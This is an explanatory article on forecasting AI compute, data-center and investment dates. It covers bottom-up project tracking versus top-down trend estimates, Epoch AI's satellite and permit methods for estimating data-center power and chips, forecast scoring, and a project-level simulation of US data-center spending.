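# Forecasting AI capability and deployment dates from project tracking and from trends

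## What is being forecast, and what are the two ways of doing it?

AI forecasting means estimating the dates, amounts and probabilities of future events in artificial intelligence, such as how much computing capacity will be running next year, when a model will reach a given score on a test, or when a product will go on sale and how many people will use it. Governments, power companies and investors plan around these forecasts. The forecasts are hard to compare because two forecasters who both write "by 2028" may be predicting different events and may have used different methods.

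Training and running a modern AI model takes very large numbers of specialized chips, so many forecasts begin with hardware. Some forecasters track individual data centers (the buildings that house the chips) through satellite images, permits and company statements, and add them up. Others start from a total, such as a chipmaker's revenue, or from a growth rate. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, publishes open data for both approaches.

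### From chip to user

AI development and deployment happen in stages. A chip designer sells chips, someone installs them in a data center, a developer uses them to train a model, then tests and releases it, and customers decide whether to use it. Each stage has milestones, which are events with a date and a condition that an outsider can check.

Forecasters usually count chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak performance. A sales milestone would be a cumulative total of 20 million H100-equivalents, which the world had roughly reached by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI's database of such totals, *AI Chip Sales*, aims to count chips that are ready to install, whether or not anyone has switched them on.

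For data centers the usual milestone is a site passing 1 gigawatt. In November 2025 Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) listed five American sites that would probably do so in 2026 and gave a month for each, from January for the New Carlisle site that Amazon runs for the developer Anthropic to July for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. These dates refer to total facility power, which includes cooling and other overhead. IT power, which covers only the computers, is lower. A year later Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put Abilene at about 824 megawatts of IT power. With the overhead factors of 1.2 to 1.4 that Epoch uses by default, total facility power would be between about 990 and 1,150 megawatts. Whether Abilene counts as a gigawatt site therefore depends on which measure the forecaster specified and, if it was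 total facility power, on the assumed overhead.

A training milestone might be a single run that uses 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI thought the largest run could reach that size within two years of November 2025 if trends held. A testing milestone might be a model solving 90% of the problems in a named test set, and a release milestone might be the day when any paying customer can get access. Adoption can be measured by users and revenue. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue went from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, so "passes $30 billion" would have been a good milestone to bet on in December 2025.

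The stages don't always move together. On the same tentative estimates, OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's running AI capacity at the end of 2025, and the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. The rest went to uses such as recommender systems, and to smaller developers and other cloud customers. A forecaster who correctly predicts the world's supply of chips can therefore still be wrong about what OpenAI trains, and an error at one stage can grow or shrink at the next.

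### Existing, on sale, in wide use

Suppose three people predict that AI will "do bookkeeping" by 2028. Anna means that a model in some laboratory will be able to close a company's monthly accounts correctly in a test. Ben means that a firm will be able to buy a product that does this. Carla means that most firms will have bought one. They use the same words, but the events they mean might happen years apart.

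Anna's event is a capability milestone. Outsiders learn of it only when the developer publishes a result or gives testers access, so the recorded date may be later than the date the ability first existed. Ben's event, a release, is a business decision. A developer can hold back a capable model because it is unsafe, it costs too much to run or there are too few chips to serve it. It can also release the model in steps, starting with selected customers, so a forecast has to specify who gets access. Carla's event depends on buyers' budgets and habits and the rules they work under. It also depends on what she counts as use, which could be a free account, a paid subscription or a firm that has reorganised its accounts department around the product.

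Evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the next. For example, a shortage of data center chips can delay Ben's date by a year without changing Anna's.

### Adding up projects, or starting from the total

Bottom-up tracking means forecasting a total or a date by following individual projects and adding them up. The term is standard in business forecasting. *Forecasting hierarchies* explains that a firm using this method forecasts each product's sales separately and then sums the results. A top-down estimate starts from an aggregate quantity or a trend rather than individual projects.

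An invented example shows the difference. At the end of 2026, a country's planners want to know how much computing capacity will start up in 2027. One planner keeps a list of three sites under construction, whose owners plan to switch on 400,000, 300,000 and 300,000 H100-equivalents during the year, a million in all. Builders have only just cleared the land at the third site, and comparable sites have taken 18 months from that point, so she moves it to 2028, which leaves 700,000. She believes her list covers 70% of the country's construction, so she divides by 0.7 to get a forecast of one million.

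Her colleague has no list, but he knows that chip sales were 200,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2026 and have been growing by 20% a quarter. Chips start running about a quarter after delivery, so those the country buys between October 2026 and September 2027 will start up in 2027. That is 200,000 + 240,000 + 288,000 + 346,000, or about 1.07 million. If installation takes two quarters, the total drops to about 895,000. If it takes one quarter but sales stay at 200,000 a quarter, the total is 800,000.

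The planner with the list needs to be able to see the projects. She must also know how long they take and the abandonment rate, which is the share of planned projects that never start construction. This information is hard to get. The sites that Epoch AI had followed by late 2025 took, or were expected to take, between 1 and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to 1 gigawatt. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-center database includes a planned site only once construction has started and completion looks reasonably likely. That rule avoids most of the guesswork about abandonment, but it means the list reaches only two to three years ahead in practice. Sites below about 100 megawatts are also easy to miss, and there may be many of them.

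Her colleague needs a stable trend, or a stable ratio between what he can measure and what he wants to know. Trends can change, as they did for the computing capacity the world adds each quarter, which Epoch AI finds grew roughly sixfold in 2023 but has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Anyone who had extended the 2023 rate for two more years would have expected quarterly additions to grow 36-fold, but at the later rate they grow about sixfold. The common ratio is price, since dividing a chipmaker's revenue by the average price of a chip gives the number of chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip-sales database reports that this method gave 2.54 million Nvidia Blackwell chips through October 2025, while Nvidia's chief executive put the number at 3 million. An error of 15% is respectable for such a simple method, but it also shows how much a somewhat wrong price, or revenue assigned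 to the wrong generation of chips, can change the total.

### Indicators, lags and the state of the data

An indicator is an observable quantity that tends to move before or with the outcome being forecast. Cleared land is an indicator for a data center, and chip sales are one for running capacity. The lag is the time between one stage or signal and the next. When a quantity grows fast, a small change in the assumed lag changes the estimate a lot. Epoch AI estimates that of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. Lags also change. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported an installation time of about three months in May 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year.

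Coverage is the share of the real total that a project list contains. Epoch's list began in November 2025 with 13 sites and about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity. By September 2026 it had 86 sites and 44%, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI gives 46% for December 3, 2026, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Part of the growth in the list's total therefore comes from finding existing sites, and treating all of it as construction would badly overestimate the pace of building. Epoch calculates coverage by comparing the list with its own top-down estimate, which is based on chip sales. Dividing the list's total by its coverage, as the planner did, therefore returns that same estimate and can't serve as an independent check on it.

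Databases get revised, and a vintage is a dataset as it stood on a given past date. On October 27, 2026, Epoch's data showed 421 megawatts of IT power at Abilene. The next day Epoch corrected this to 618, and on November 1 it recorded new equipment that brought the site to 824. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lists the correction under revisions and the new equipment under building progress. People who later study forecasts need this log, because without it they would judge what a forecaster could have known in mid-October using a figure published afterward.

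A nowcast is an estimate of the present or very near future, made before official figures exist. Epoch AI's ranking of the largest sites is an example. The November 6, 2026 edition listed New Carlisle first with 1,037 megawatts, ahead of Colossus 2 in Memphis with 946. By the end of the month, Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 first with 1,246 megawatts.

In a backtest, the tester gives a method only the data up to a past date, then compares its forecasts with what happened next. Epoch AI's model for inferring IT power from cooling equipment gives estimates between 77% and 118% of the available reference values, but this isn't a backtest, because Epoch had tuned the model on those values.

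### Keeping score

Data-center estimates were hard to check long before the AI boom. *Sources of data center energy estimates* (Mytton and Ashtine, 2022) reviewed 258 estimates of data-center energy use from 46 publications, along with the 676 sources behind them. Only 31% of the sources were peer-reviewed, and many of the calculations were difficult to validate. A forecast with a date is easier to check, provided someone records it and returns to it.

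The simplest measure is the error in months. If a forecaster names March and the site opens in July, the error is four months. Keeping the sign shows whether the forecasts tend to be too early or too late. Errors of +6, −1 and +4 months average 3.7 in size and +3 with their signs, which suggests that the forecaster tends to name dates that are too early. Leaving out milestones until they are reached makes the average error look too small. A site due in January and still unfinished in December, for example, is already at least 11 months late.

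Many forecasters give a range instead of a single value. These ranges can be tested by checking whether they contain the outcome as often as claimed. Epoch AI suggests that 80% of its IT power estimates lie within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 1,000 megawatts, this means a range of roughly 710 to 1,400. If the true values for 20 such sites became known, about 16 should fall within their ranges. If only ten did, the forecaster was overconfident, while all 20 would suggest that the ranges are wider than they need to be. Four or five sites are too few for the test to be very informative.

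The standard measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score. It is the average of (*p* − *o*)² over all the questions, where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A forecaster who gives 70% to a site passing 1 gigawatt by December scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it does and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Overstating confidence worsens the average score. If events of this sort happen 70% of the time, a forecast of 70% scores 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 on average, while a forecast of 100% scores 0.30.

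### The plan and the record

In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) distinguished two kinds of information that a forecaster can use. Singular information concerns the case at hand, such as a particular building's contractor and schedule. Distributional information concerns how similar cases turned out. They argued that people rely on singular information even when it is scarce. A well-known result is the planning fallacy, where people underestimate how long their own projects will take despite long experience of missed deadlines.

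Projects run late partly because many different things can delay them. A building opens on time only if no delivery is late, no strike breaks out, and the weather holds. Each disturbance is unlikely, but with ten independent ones at 5% each, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, about 40%. Kahneman and Tversky argued that padding the schedule seldom fixes this, because the padded date stays too close to the original one. They recommended starting instead from how long such projects usually last. Later work calls this the outside view, and calls reasoning from the project's own plan the inside view. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), Kahneman and Dan Lovallo blamed the inside view for over-optimistic forecasts.

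Kahneman's favourite case was a writing project of his own. According to an account in McKinsey Quarterly, he asked a colleague how similar teams had fared. The colleague estimated that 40% had failed and the others had taken seven to ten years, which gives both a failure rate and a lag. Bent Flyvbjerg and two colleagues later developed the idea into a formal procedure called reference class forecasting. *From Nobel Prize to project management* (2006) describes its first use in project management, on a planned tram line in Edinburgh.

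Bottom-up tracking can use either the inside view or the outside view, although it resembles the inside view in looking closely at particular projects. The planner in the invented country took the owners' word for the first two sites, which is the inside view, and moved the date of the last one because of how long comparable sites had taken, which is the outside view. Top-down estimates can also use either view. Epoch AI expected the world's AI computing capacity to roughly triple again in 2026, and it based this partly on what the big cloud companies said they would spend, which is inside-view evidence. It took an outside view of Anthropic's revenue, which had tripled in a quarter and at that pace would grow about 80-fold in a year. It judged the pace almost certainly unsustainable, and noted that the tenfold growth of 2025 was already the fastest on record for a company of that size.

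The outside view needs a reference class, and choosing one is difficult. All large data centers form a big but mixed class, while a single builder's sites are more alike but may number only four. Kahneman and Tversky suggested that changing units can help, because projects with little in common in absolute cost may still be comparable in percentage overrun. The same should hold for delay as a share of planned construction time. Kahneman and Tversky also said that nobody had yet systematically evaluated their procedures, and that some questions, such as the date of a cure for leukemia, have almost no reference class. There are enough data centers to leave a record of delays, but a model's first success at a task happens only once, so a forecaster who wants an outside view of it has to argue about which earlier events resemble it.

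## What can satellite images and permits show about a data center?

Outsiders can use satellite images to locate a data center, follow its construction and estimate how much electricity its computers could draw. These observations help researchers work out the site's size and opening date, which they need to record how long data centers take to build. Permits and company statements add details about equipment and plans. The chips are indoors, so researchers usually have to infer their type and number.

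Epoch AI counts buildings as one data center if they are close together, usually less than 10 kilometers apart, and share a hardware owner or operator. At the end of November 2026, it listed 99 data centers with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power and 20.4 gigawatts of total facility power.

### Finding a site

A search usually starts with a tip from a news report, a company announcement or another database, and the tip may be vague. The New York Times alerted Epoch AI to Amazon data centers in Mississippi. The researchers searched satellite images of Madison County and found a large patch of freshly cleared land, with buildings that resembled an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana. They have also found sites by accident, including Amazon and Microsoft sites they discovered while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in Ohio.

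A large AI data center differs from a warehouse or a factory mainly in the equipment around it. The chips give off so much heat that cooling units, usually rectangular boxes with fans on top, stand beside the building or on its roof. Rows of backup generators, mostly diesel, stand along the walls. A nearby substation receives power from the grid. In the United States, it typically looks like a gray slab with metal boxes and cables on it. Epoch AI looks for all three together, since other industrial buildings may have one or two of them.

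The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains in more detail how to read the images. Its author worked on Epoch's database and annotated some of the images in it, so it isn't an independent test of the method. What an analyst can recognize depends on resolution. In the free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites, each pixel is ten meters across, which is enough to see cleared land and the outline of a large building. An analyst needs pixels of 50 centimeters or less to pick out generators and substations, and 30 centimeters or less to see the small fans on some cooling units. A recent image that sharp can cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars.

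The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts can reliably find data centers from images alone, because the buildings look too generic and the equipment varies. In China and the United Arab Emirates, for example, the substation may be inside a building. A substation next to a data center may also serve a different customer. Epoch's search in Mississippi succeeded, but it began with the name of a county, so it didn't rely on images alone.

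### What the paperwork adds

Diesel generators pollute the air, so American data centers normally need an air quality permit for them, and local governments often publish the documents online. The documents show how many generators a site will have and how powerful each one is. Some applications also include blueprints, the planned number of buildings and the owner's name. Builders often install enough backup power to run the whole site at its peak, so the generators' total capacity is a rough measure of the site's size. Epoch AI warns that backup capacity is sometimes far below the peak, and increasingly so at the largest AI data centers. In those cases, the generator total would underestimate the site's size.

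A permit shows what a builder is allowed to do, which can differ from what it actually does. The Federation of American Scientists describes an example at Colossus, a data center in Memphis owned by the AI developer xAI. The local permits available in 2024 were for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October 2025 shows 12, within the 15 allowed by its new permit. An estimate of on-site power based on the permits would have missed more than half of the turbines in April 2025.

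Company statements need the same checking. Khazna, a data-center builder in the United Arab Emirates, announced on October 15, 2024 that it had broken ground at a site in Ajman, and a satellite image from the day before supports this. On April 21, 2025 it announced that the steel structures were complete. But an image from 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the Federation of American Scientists found that the steel frame was only nearing completion around August. The analyst concedes that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but in that case the announcement is of little use as a milestone, because outsiders can't tell what had been completed. Khazna also changed its opening date. In October 2024 it promised that the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, and six months later it said an initial phase would be operating in December 2026.

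### From cooling equipment to megawatts

Nearly all the electricity that a computer uses turns into heat, which the cooling system has to remove. An estimate of how much heat the cooling units can handle is therefore also a clue to how much power the computers can draw. Epoch AI collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products and found that capacity depends closely on features visible from above, such as the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space of the unit. It fitted separate models for different types of equipment. The rest is arithmetic:

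IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling system also removes heat from power supplies and lighting, so dividing by the cooling overhead leaves the computers' share. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is normally the energy a whole facility uses over some period divided by the energy its computers use. Peak PUE is the most power the facility can draw divided by the most its computers can draw. It tends to be somewhat higher than average PUE because cooling takes more power on hot days. Google's data centers averaged a PUE of 1.09 in 2025, but Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for Google and other very large cloud companies. For everyone else it assumes 1.4, unless it has better information about the site.

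Colossus 2, a newer and larger site in Memphis, is a simple case. An image from September 2025 shows 121 air-cooled chillers. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that they can cool 200 megawatts, or about 1.65 megawatts each. If that is IT power and the peak PUE is 1.4, the whole facility could draw 280 megawatts. Epoch AI estimates that average consumption is only 60% to 80% of capacity, because of idle time and maintenance.

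Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, is one of the few where the cooling model can be checked against a document. One building there has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and the model's estimate of its cooling capacity is 210.5 megawatts. A permit document lists the capacity as a flow of 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By industry convention, 3 gallons a minute correspond to one "cooling tower ton", which is 4,396 watts of heat. The listed flow is therefore equivalent to 48,160 tons, or about 211.7 megawatts, which is within 1% of the model's estimate.

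This confirms only the first step, though. Cooling capacity lies between IT power and total facility power, so with a peak PUE of 1.2 the building's IT power should be between 175 and 210 megawatts. Yet Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists each building there at 79 megawatts. The cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts is about 2.7 times that, a gap far too large for power supplies and lighting to explain. The lower figure must rest on some other evidence or assumption, perhaps that Google installed much more cooling than the computers need. Even a very accurate count of cooling capacity can therefore leave IT power uncertain by more than a factor of two.

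### From megawatts to chips

Sometimes a company discloses how many chips it has installed. Epoch AI then works out the power from the chips, a method it trusts more than counting fans:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × IT overhead

Server power per chip includes a share of the power used by the processors, memory and networking in the same machine. The IT overhead, which Epoch sets at 1.14, covers computing equipment outside the AI servers. According to a stock market filing, the first group of computers at Colossus 2 had about 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 processors and 210 megawatts of "compute power". Epoch took this phrase to mean server power and multiplied by 1.14 to get 239 megawatts of IT power. A GB200 is strictly a unit containing two B200 chips, but companies that write "GB200" usually mean the single chips, so taking the term literally would usually double the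 chip count.

For most sites there is no disclosure, and the calculation has to run the other way:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Chip power is the data-sheet figure for the chip alone, and the server overhead accounts for the rest of the machine. For servers without Nvidia chips, Epoch AI uses a combined overhead of 1.74, taken from an Nvidia system. At that overhead, a building with 100 megawatts of IT power and chips that use 1,000 watts each would hold 100,000,000 ÷ (1,000 × 1.74), or about 57,500 chips.

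The last step converts chips into H100-equivalents:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip ÷ 1.979 × 10¹⁵

Epoch AI calculates H100-equivalents by dividing total computing speed by the peak speed of one H100 in 8-bit arithmetic. As far as Epoch knows, most large training runs use this number format. Data sheets often list a doubled speed that chips reach only with a shortcut called sparsity, which most users can't apply, so Epoch halves those figures. The first 110,000 processors at Colossus 2 equal 278,000 H100s by this measure, or about 2.5 each.

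Estimating a data center's computing capacity requires knowing the type of chip, which satellite images can't show. Epoch AI guesses the type from estimates of which company bought which chips and when, assuming that chips start work one quarter after their sale. For example, it would assign Nvidia B200s to a Microsoft building that opened by the second quarter of 2025, and a mix of two generations of Google's own chips to a Google building that opened in early 2026. The first three buildings in Omaha have 79 megawatts each, but in Epoch AI's log they add about 40,000, 48,000 and 111,000 H100-equivalents, in the order in which they opened. A wrong guess about the chip generation could therefore more than double or halve a building's estimated computing capacity without changing its power.

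On November 6, 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate of the computing capacity of a Huawei data center in Wuhu, China, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents, although its power estimate fell only from 199 to 197 megawatts. The old estimate assumed about 100,000 chips of a single Huawei type, while the new one assumes a mixture that includes an older Huawei model and Nvidia chips. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the type and number of chips, or about power consumption. The Wuhu revision supports their argument about chips. Images reveal more about power, because the equipment that supplies it and carries away the heat is usually outdoors.

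### Working out when a building opened

Construction follows a sequence that is easy to see from above. Builders clear the land, lay foundations, put up a steel frame and close the roof, then add the cooling units and generators. The remaining work is mostly indoors. Epoch AI dates a site's first operation from the first sign that it is drawing power, which may come from official documents or from pictures of a finished building with its equipment in place. By default, it assumes a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete, which allows time to fit out the interior, install the racks and connect the network. If the cooling or power equipment is still missing by then, Epoch waits until it has evidence of both.

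Free low-resolution images arrive about every three days when clouds don't interfere, but high-resolution ones are sporadic. By November 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* had only five high-resolution images for more than two years of construction, the latest from July. An event between two images can be dated only approximately, and a site's capacity may have grown by the time anyone records it. A campus might already be at 1.2 or 1.5 gigawatts when the data first show it above 1.

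Researchers use small details in satellite images to judge whether a data center is operating. At a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* treats colored smears on the cooling fans as a sign of operation, because moving blades leave them in satellite images. In March 2026, water vapor was visible above some of Building 1's cooling towers but not at Building 4, which still had a crane over it. Epoch therefore left Building 4 out of its count of operational buildings. By May, Building 4's fans were turning and cars were parked outside, so Epoch counted it as operational.

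Epoch AI used several kinds of evidence to date the buildings at Abilene. In late September 2025, many cars were neatly parked beside Building 1, while trucks and construction equipment still surrounded Building 2. Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete the following March, but in April Oracle, which owns the chips, wrote that 200 megawatts were operational, enough for only two buildings. Epoch allowed another month and chose May 23 for Buildings 3 and 4. It chose September 10, 2026, for Buildings 5 and 6 because an Oracle executive told investors that day that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 megawatts. Epoch assumed that "delivered" meant the chips were ready to use.

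There is no such evidence for Buildings 7 and 8. Epoch AI noted that Building 8 in March 2026 looked roughly as far along as Building 3 had in September 2025. By Epoch's count, Building 3 started about seven months after that, so Epoch projected an early November start for Building 8 and listed November 1 for both buildings. The site's listed total of 824 megawatts therefore depends on an inference from Building 3's pace. The site's log now lists a late May start for Building 3, eight months after the September image, which would move Building 8's start to late November.

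A data center can look complete in satellite images months before it operates. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the cooling units and generators of the first building all looked complete on September 26, 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*. The whole building looked complete by late January. Microsoft later said the building became operational on April 16, 2026, more than six months after the September image. Epoch AI notes that some companies call a site "operational" when it begins to draw power, and others when its computers come online.

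### How wrong can an estimate be?

Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an Abilene building listed at 103 megawatts, that means a range of about 74 to 144 megawatts. The cooling model's errors could in principle be larger, because product specifications imply that a cooling unit's real capacity can be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it. Satellite images don't show fan speed. Epoch hasn't seen errors that large in practice, but it has known the true cooling capacity in only two cases.

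More sources can narrow the range. Epoch AI has six estimates of the power of an Abilene building, some from direct reports and others based on cooling equipment or chips. They run from 139 to 190 megawatts of total facility power, and Epoch considers 147 the most trustworthy. Even the lowest estimate gives 8 × 139 = 1,112 megawatts for the full campus, so Abilene should pass 1 gigawatt of total facility power once all eight buildings are running. The estimates are less helpful for predicting when it will pass that mark, because the site needs seven buildings at 147 megawatts each but only six at 190.

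Capacity estimates sometimes rely more on one source than another. In June 2026, the filing for Colossus 2 implied at least 830 megawatts of server power after a planned expansion, which Epoch AI converted into 946 megawatts of IT power. The visible cooling equipment could support about 850 megawatts, and the power equipment about 900. Epoch took this as confirmation that the expansion had happened on time. That seems reasonable, since the equipment had grown to about the right size. But both equipment-based estimates were 5% to 10% below the published figure, which is based on the company's own.

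For the older Colossus site, the Federation of American Scientists gives a range of 200 to 500 megawatts from Epoch's calculations and finds it consistent with the expected 300. The range is so wide that almost any plausible figure would have fit. The report's estimate for a substation at the site was more successful. The local utility had marked a neighboring substation of similar size as 150 megawatts, so the author inferred about 150 for this one too, which matched the utility's announcement of an additional 150 megawatts. But the announcement dates from May 2025, several months before the image the author used, so the estimate wasn't a blind prediction.

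Mistaking one type of equipment for another is more serious than misjudging its capacity. When Epoch AI first analyzed the Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers, which use water, and the model returned 1.5 gigawatts. Epoch considered this unrealistic for a building of that size, and later learned what the units were. It now lists the first building at 369 megawatts of IT power, about a quarter of the original estimate. Epoch might not have noticed an error of 50%, because the result could have seemed plausible for the building.

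### What stays out of sight

The method works best for very large buildings with cooling equipment outside. Epoch AI reports that Amazon's standard design has no obvious external fans, yet can house tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI's cooling model doesn't cover such buildings, but Epoch expects the design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space. Small data centers are a more lasting problem, because they attract less news and can occupy ordinary commercial buildings.

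Images also don't show who uses the computers. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent capacity from cloud companies, often under secret terms, and one site may serve several developers. For the Omaha site, Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as the user but marks this as speculative. A forecaster may therefore know a site's size but not whose next model it will train. A finished building may also be partly empty, so for the Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, Epoch AI multiplies the chip capacity by a reported rack occupancy of about 76%.

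Before the ground is cleared, permits and announcements are the only evidence of a planned data center, because satellite images have nothing to show. Epoch AI regards permits as one of the most reliable sources on future plans, but builders revise their plans. In May 2026, Epoch AI saw that Microsoft had regraded part of the Wisconsin site to make way for a new nine-building design. Some local governments don't publish permits, and access varies even more between countries. For one building in Inner Mongolia, the best evidence on timing was a local government notice about a completion filing, and Epoch AI added three months for installing the servers.

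Epoch AI deliberately leaves most data centers that opened before 2024 out of its database. Its estimate of the database's share of world capacity, 46% in December 2026, uses a world total derived from chip sales, so the share depends on how long chips are assumed to take to install. At the end of 2025, a list with 6 million H100-equivalents would have covered 38% of the world total if installation took one quarter and 50% if it took two.

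The list and the total aren't fully independent, either. Epoch AI uses its chip-ownership data to guess what is inside many of the buildings, and its data on chips owned by xAI and Amazon draw on its analysis of their buildings. It leaves out those parts of the data to avoid circular reasoning, but an error in the remaining sales data could affect both the capacity of the listed sites and the total. The 90% range for coverage is wide enough to matter for any forecast that scales up from the list, because the world would have about 1.3 times the listed capacity at 79% coverage and about 3.3 times at 30%.

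## How does a list of projects become a forecast with dates and odds?

A list of planned data centers shows what developers hope to build. Turning it into a forecast requires estimating how many projects will go ahead, when work will start and how long it will take. *Estimating Aggregate Data Center Investment with Project-level Data* (Brandsaas, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) does this for the United States. The five economists work at the Federal Reserve Board, but the paper presents their own views. They forecast spending in dollars and begin at an earlier stage than Epoch AI does, with projects that haven't broken ground.

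Their list comes from Dodge Construction Network, a company that collects reports on building projects, and runs from 2003 to September 2025. By then it included more than $1 trillion of planned data center projects that had not yet started. Dodge often files one report on a large campus and later files separate reports on its buildings, so adding them all up would count some projects twice. The economists merged the linked reports and removed the duplicates that Dodge had marked.

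### What happened to earlier plans

The method needs three parameters: the abandonment rate, the time from plan to start, and the time from start to completion. Brandsaas and colleagues estimated them from projects that had already left the planning stage, either by starting or by being abandoned. They counted a project as abandoned if it had spent 48 months in planning, because about 95% of projects that start do so by then.

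| | All projects | Projects above $250 million |
|---|---|---|
| Abandonment rate | 0.33 (1,711 projects) | 0.30 (169 projects) |
| Months from plan to start | mean 11, median 6, middle 80% from 2 to 26 | mean 15, median 9, middle 80% from 2 to 37 |
| Months from start to completion | mean 9, median 9, middle 80% from 3 to 17 | mean 20, median 18, middle 80% from 10 to 35 |

These numbers give dates and odds for a single project. Of the projects that went ahead, half started within six months and 90% within 26. Since only two thirds go ahead, a new plan has about a 34% chance of starting within six months (0.67 × 0.5) and a 60% chance of starting within 26 months (0.67 × 0.9). For a project above $250 million, the chance is 35% within nine months and 63% within 37. The average time to start, 11 months, is therefore a poor forecast for any particular project. It is more useful for forecasting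 a national total, where early and late starts partly offset each other.

### From one project to a national total

Expensive projects take longer to build, so Brandsaas and colleagues fitted a line that relates building time to value:

*T* = 19.15 + 2.15 × ln(*V*)

Here *T* is the number of months from start to completion, *V* is the project's value in billions of dollars and ln is the natural logarithm. For a $1 billion project the logarithm is zero, so construction takes about 19 months. Each tenfold increase in value adds about five months, so a $100 million project takes about 14 months and a $10 billion one about 24.

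The model then spreads the money evenly, so that a project spends *V* ÷ *T* in each month of construction. Real projects don't spend evenly. The Census Bureau estimates that very large building projects that take more than three years typically spend about half of their value in the first year and 90% by the end of the second. But those figures are for buildings, and servers are installed later. The economists chose an even pace as a compromise between early spending on buildings and later spending on servers, and another forecaster could easily substitute a different pace.

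If a $1 billion project joins the list in January 2026, the model predicts that it will break ground 11 months later, in December 2026, and finish about 19 months after that, in July 2028. During construction, it would spend $1 billion ÷ 19.15, or about $52 million a month. Allowing for the one-in-three chance that the project never starts, the expected spending is $35 million a month. That is the right number to add to a national total, even though the project itself will spend either about $52 million a month or nothing.

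The national total for month *t* is the sum over all projects under construction:

Investment in month *t* = sum of (*V* ÷ *T*) for every project that has started but not finished by month *t*

For projects that have already broken ground, the model uses the recorded start date and estimates only the completion date. American statistics usually give monthly and quarterly totals as annual rates, meaning what a full year would come to at that pace, and the forecasts below do the same.

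### Why the odds have two peaks

Brandsaas and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations, because a single calculation with average values would give one number and no odds. Each simulation draws values for the parameters, randomly selects which planned projects developers will abandon, and adds up the spending on the rest. If the total falls within a given range in 900 of the 1,000 simulations, the model's probability for that range is 90%.

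Averaged over the runs, investment rises from about $60 billion in the fourth quarter of 2024 to $180 billion a year later and $370 billion in the second quarter of 2026. For that quarter, the 5th percentile is about $240 billion and the 95th is about $450 billion.

The results have two peaks, because a handful of projects, such as OpenAI's Stargate, are so large that the total depends heavily on whether they survive. Suppose that all the ordinary projects together will spend about $250 billion, and that one giant project, with a two-thirds chance of going ahead, would add $150 billion. The total will then be close to $400 billion two times out of three and close to $250 billion otherwise. The mean is $350 billion, a total that almost never occurs, and the median is about $400 billion. In the real simulations too, the peak at the higher total is the larger one and the median is above the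 mean. If the chance of abandonment rose above 50%, the peak at the lower total would become the larger one and the median would drop, even if the mean moved only moderately.

Actual construction starts are also uneven from month to month. Guckes and Bell (2026), in *September 2026 Data Center Report*, counted $84.1 billion of data center starts in the first seven months of 2026. July accounted for only $2.7 billion of that, compared with an average of nearly $14 billion a month over the previous six months.

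The mean responds to abandonment more simply, falling roughly in proportion to the share of projects that survive. If the abandonment rate rises from 0.33 to 0.45, that share falls from 67% to 55%, a drop of about 18%. The mean therefore falls from $370 billion to roughly $304 billion. This is an approximation because projects already under construction can't be abandoned in the model.

That calculation also shows why the published 90% range, $240 billion to $450 billion, should be wider. The simulations vary the abandonment rate with a standard deviation of only 0.01, which is the uncertainty about its average over more than two decades. In individual years the rate ranged from about 0.2 to 0.45. The mean forecast would be about $440 billion at a rate of 0.2 and about $304 billion at 0.45, so the abandonment rate in a single year could by itself move the mean across most of the published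 range. The simulations mostly measure chance differences in which projects survive, and they leave out most of the risk that 2026 will be an unusual year for all projects.

### After the first year

A new plan won't lead to much spending for about 11 months. The list ends in September 2025, so projects already on it account for nearly all the spending until about August 2026, and forecasting that period doesn't require guessing about new plans. After that, projects proposed too late to be on the list begin to break ground.

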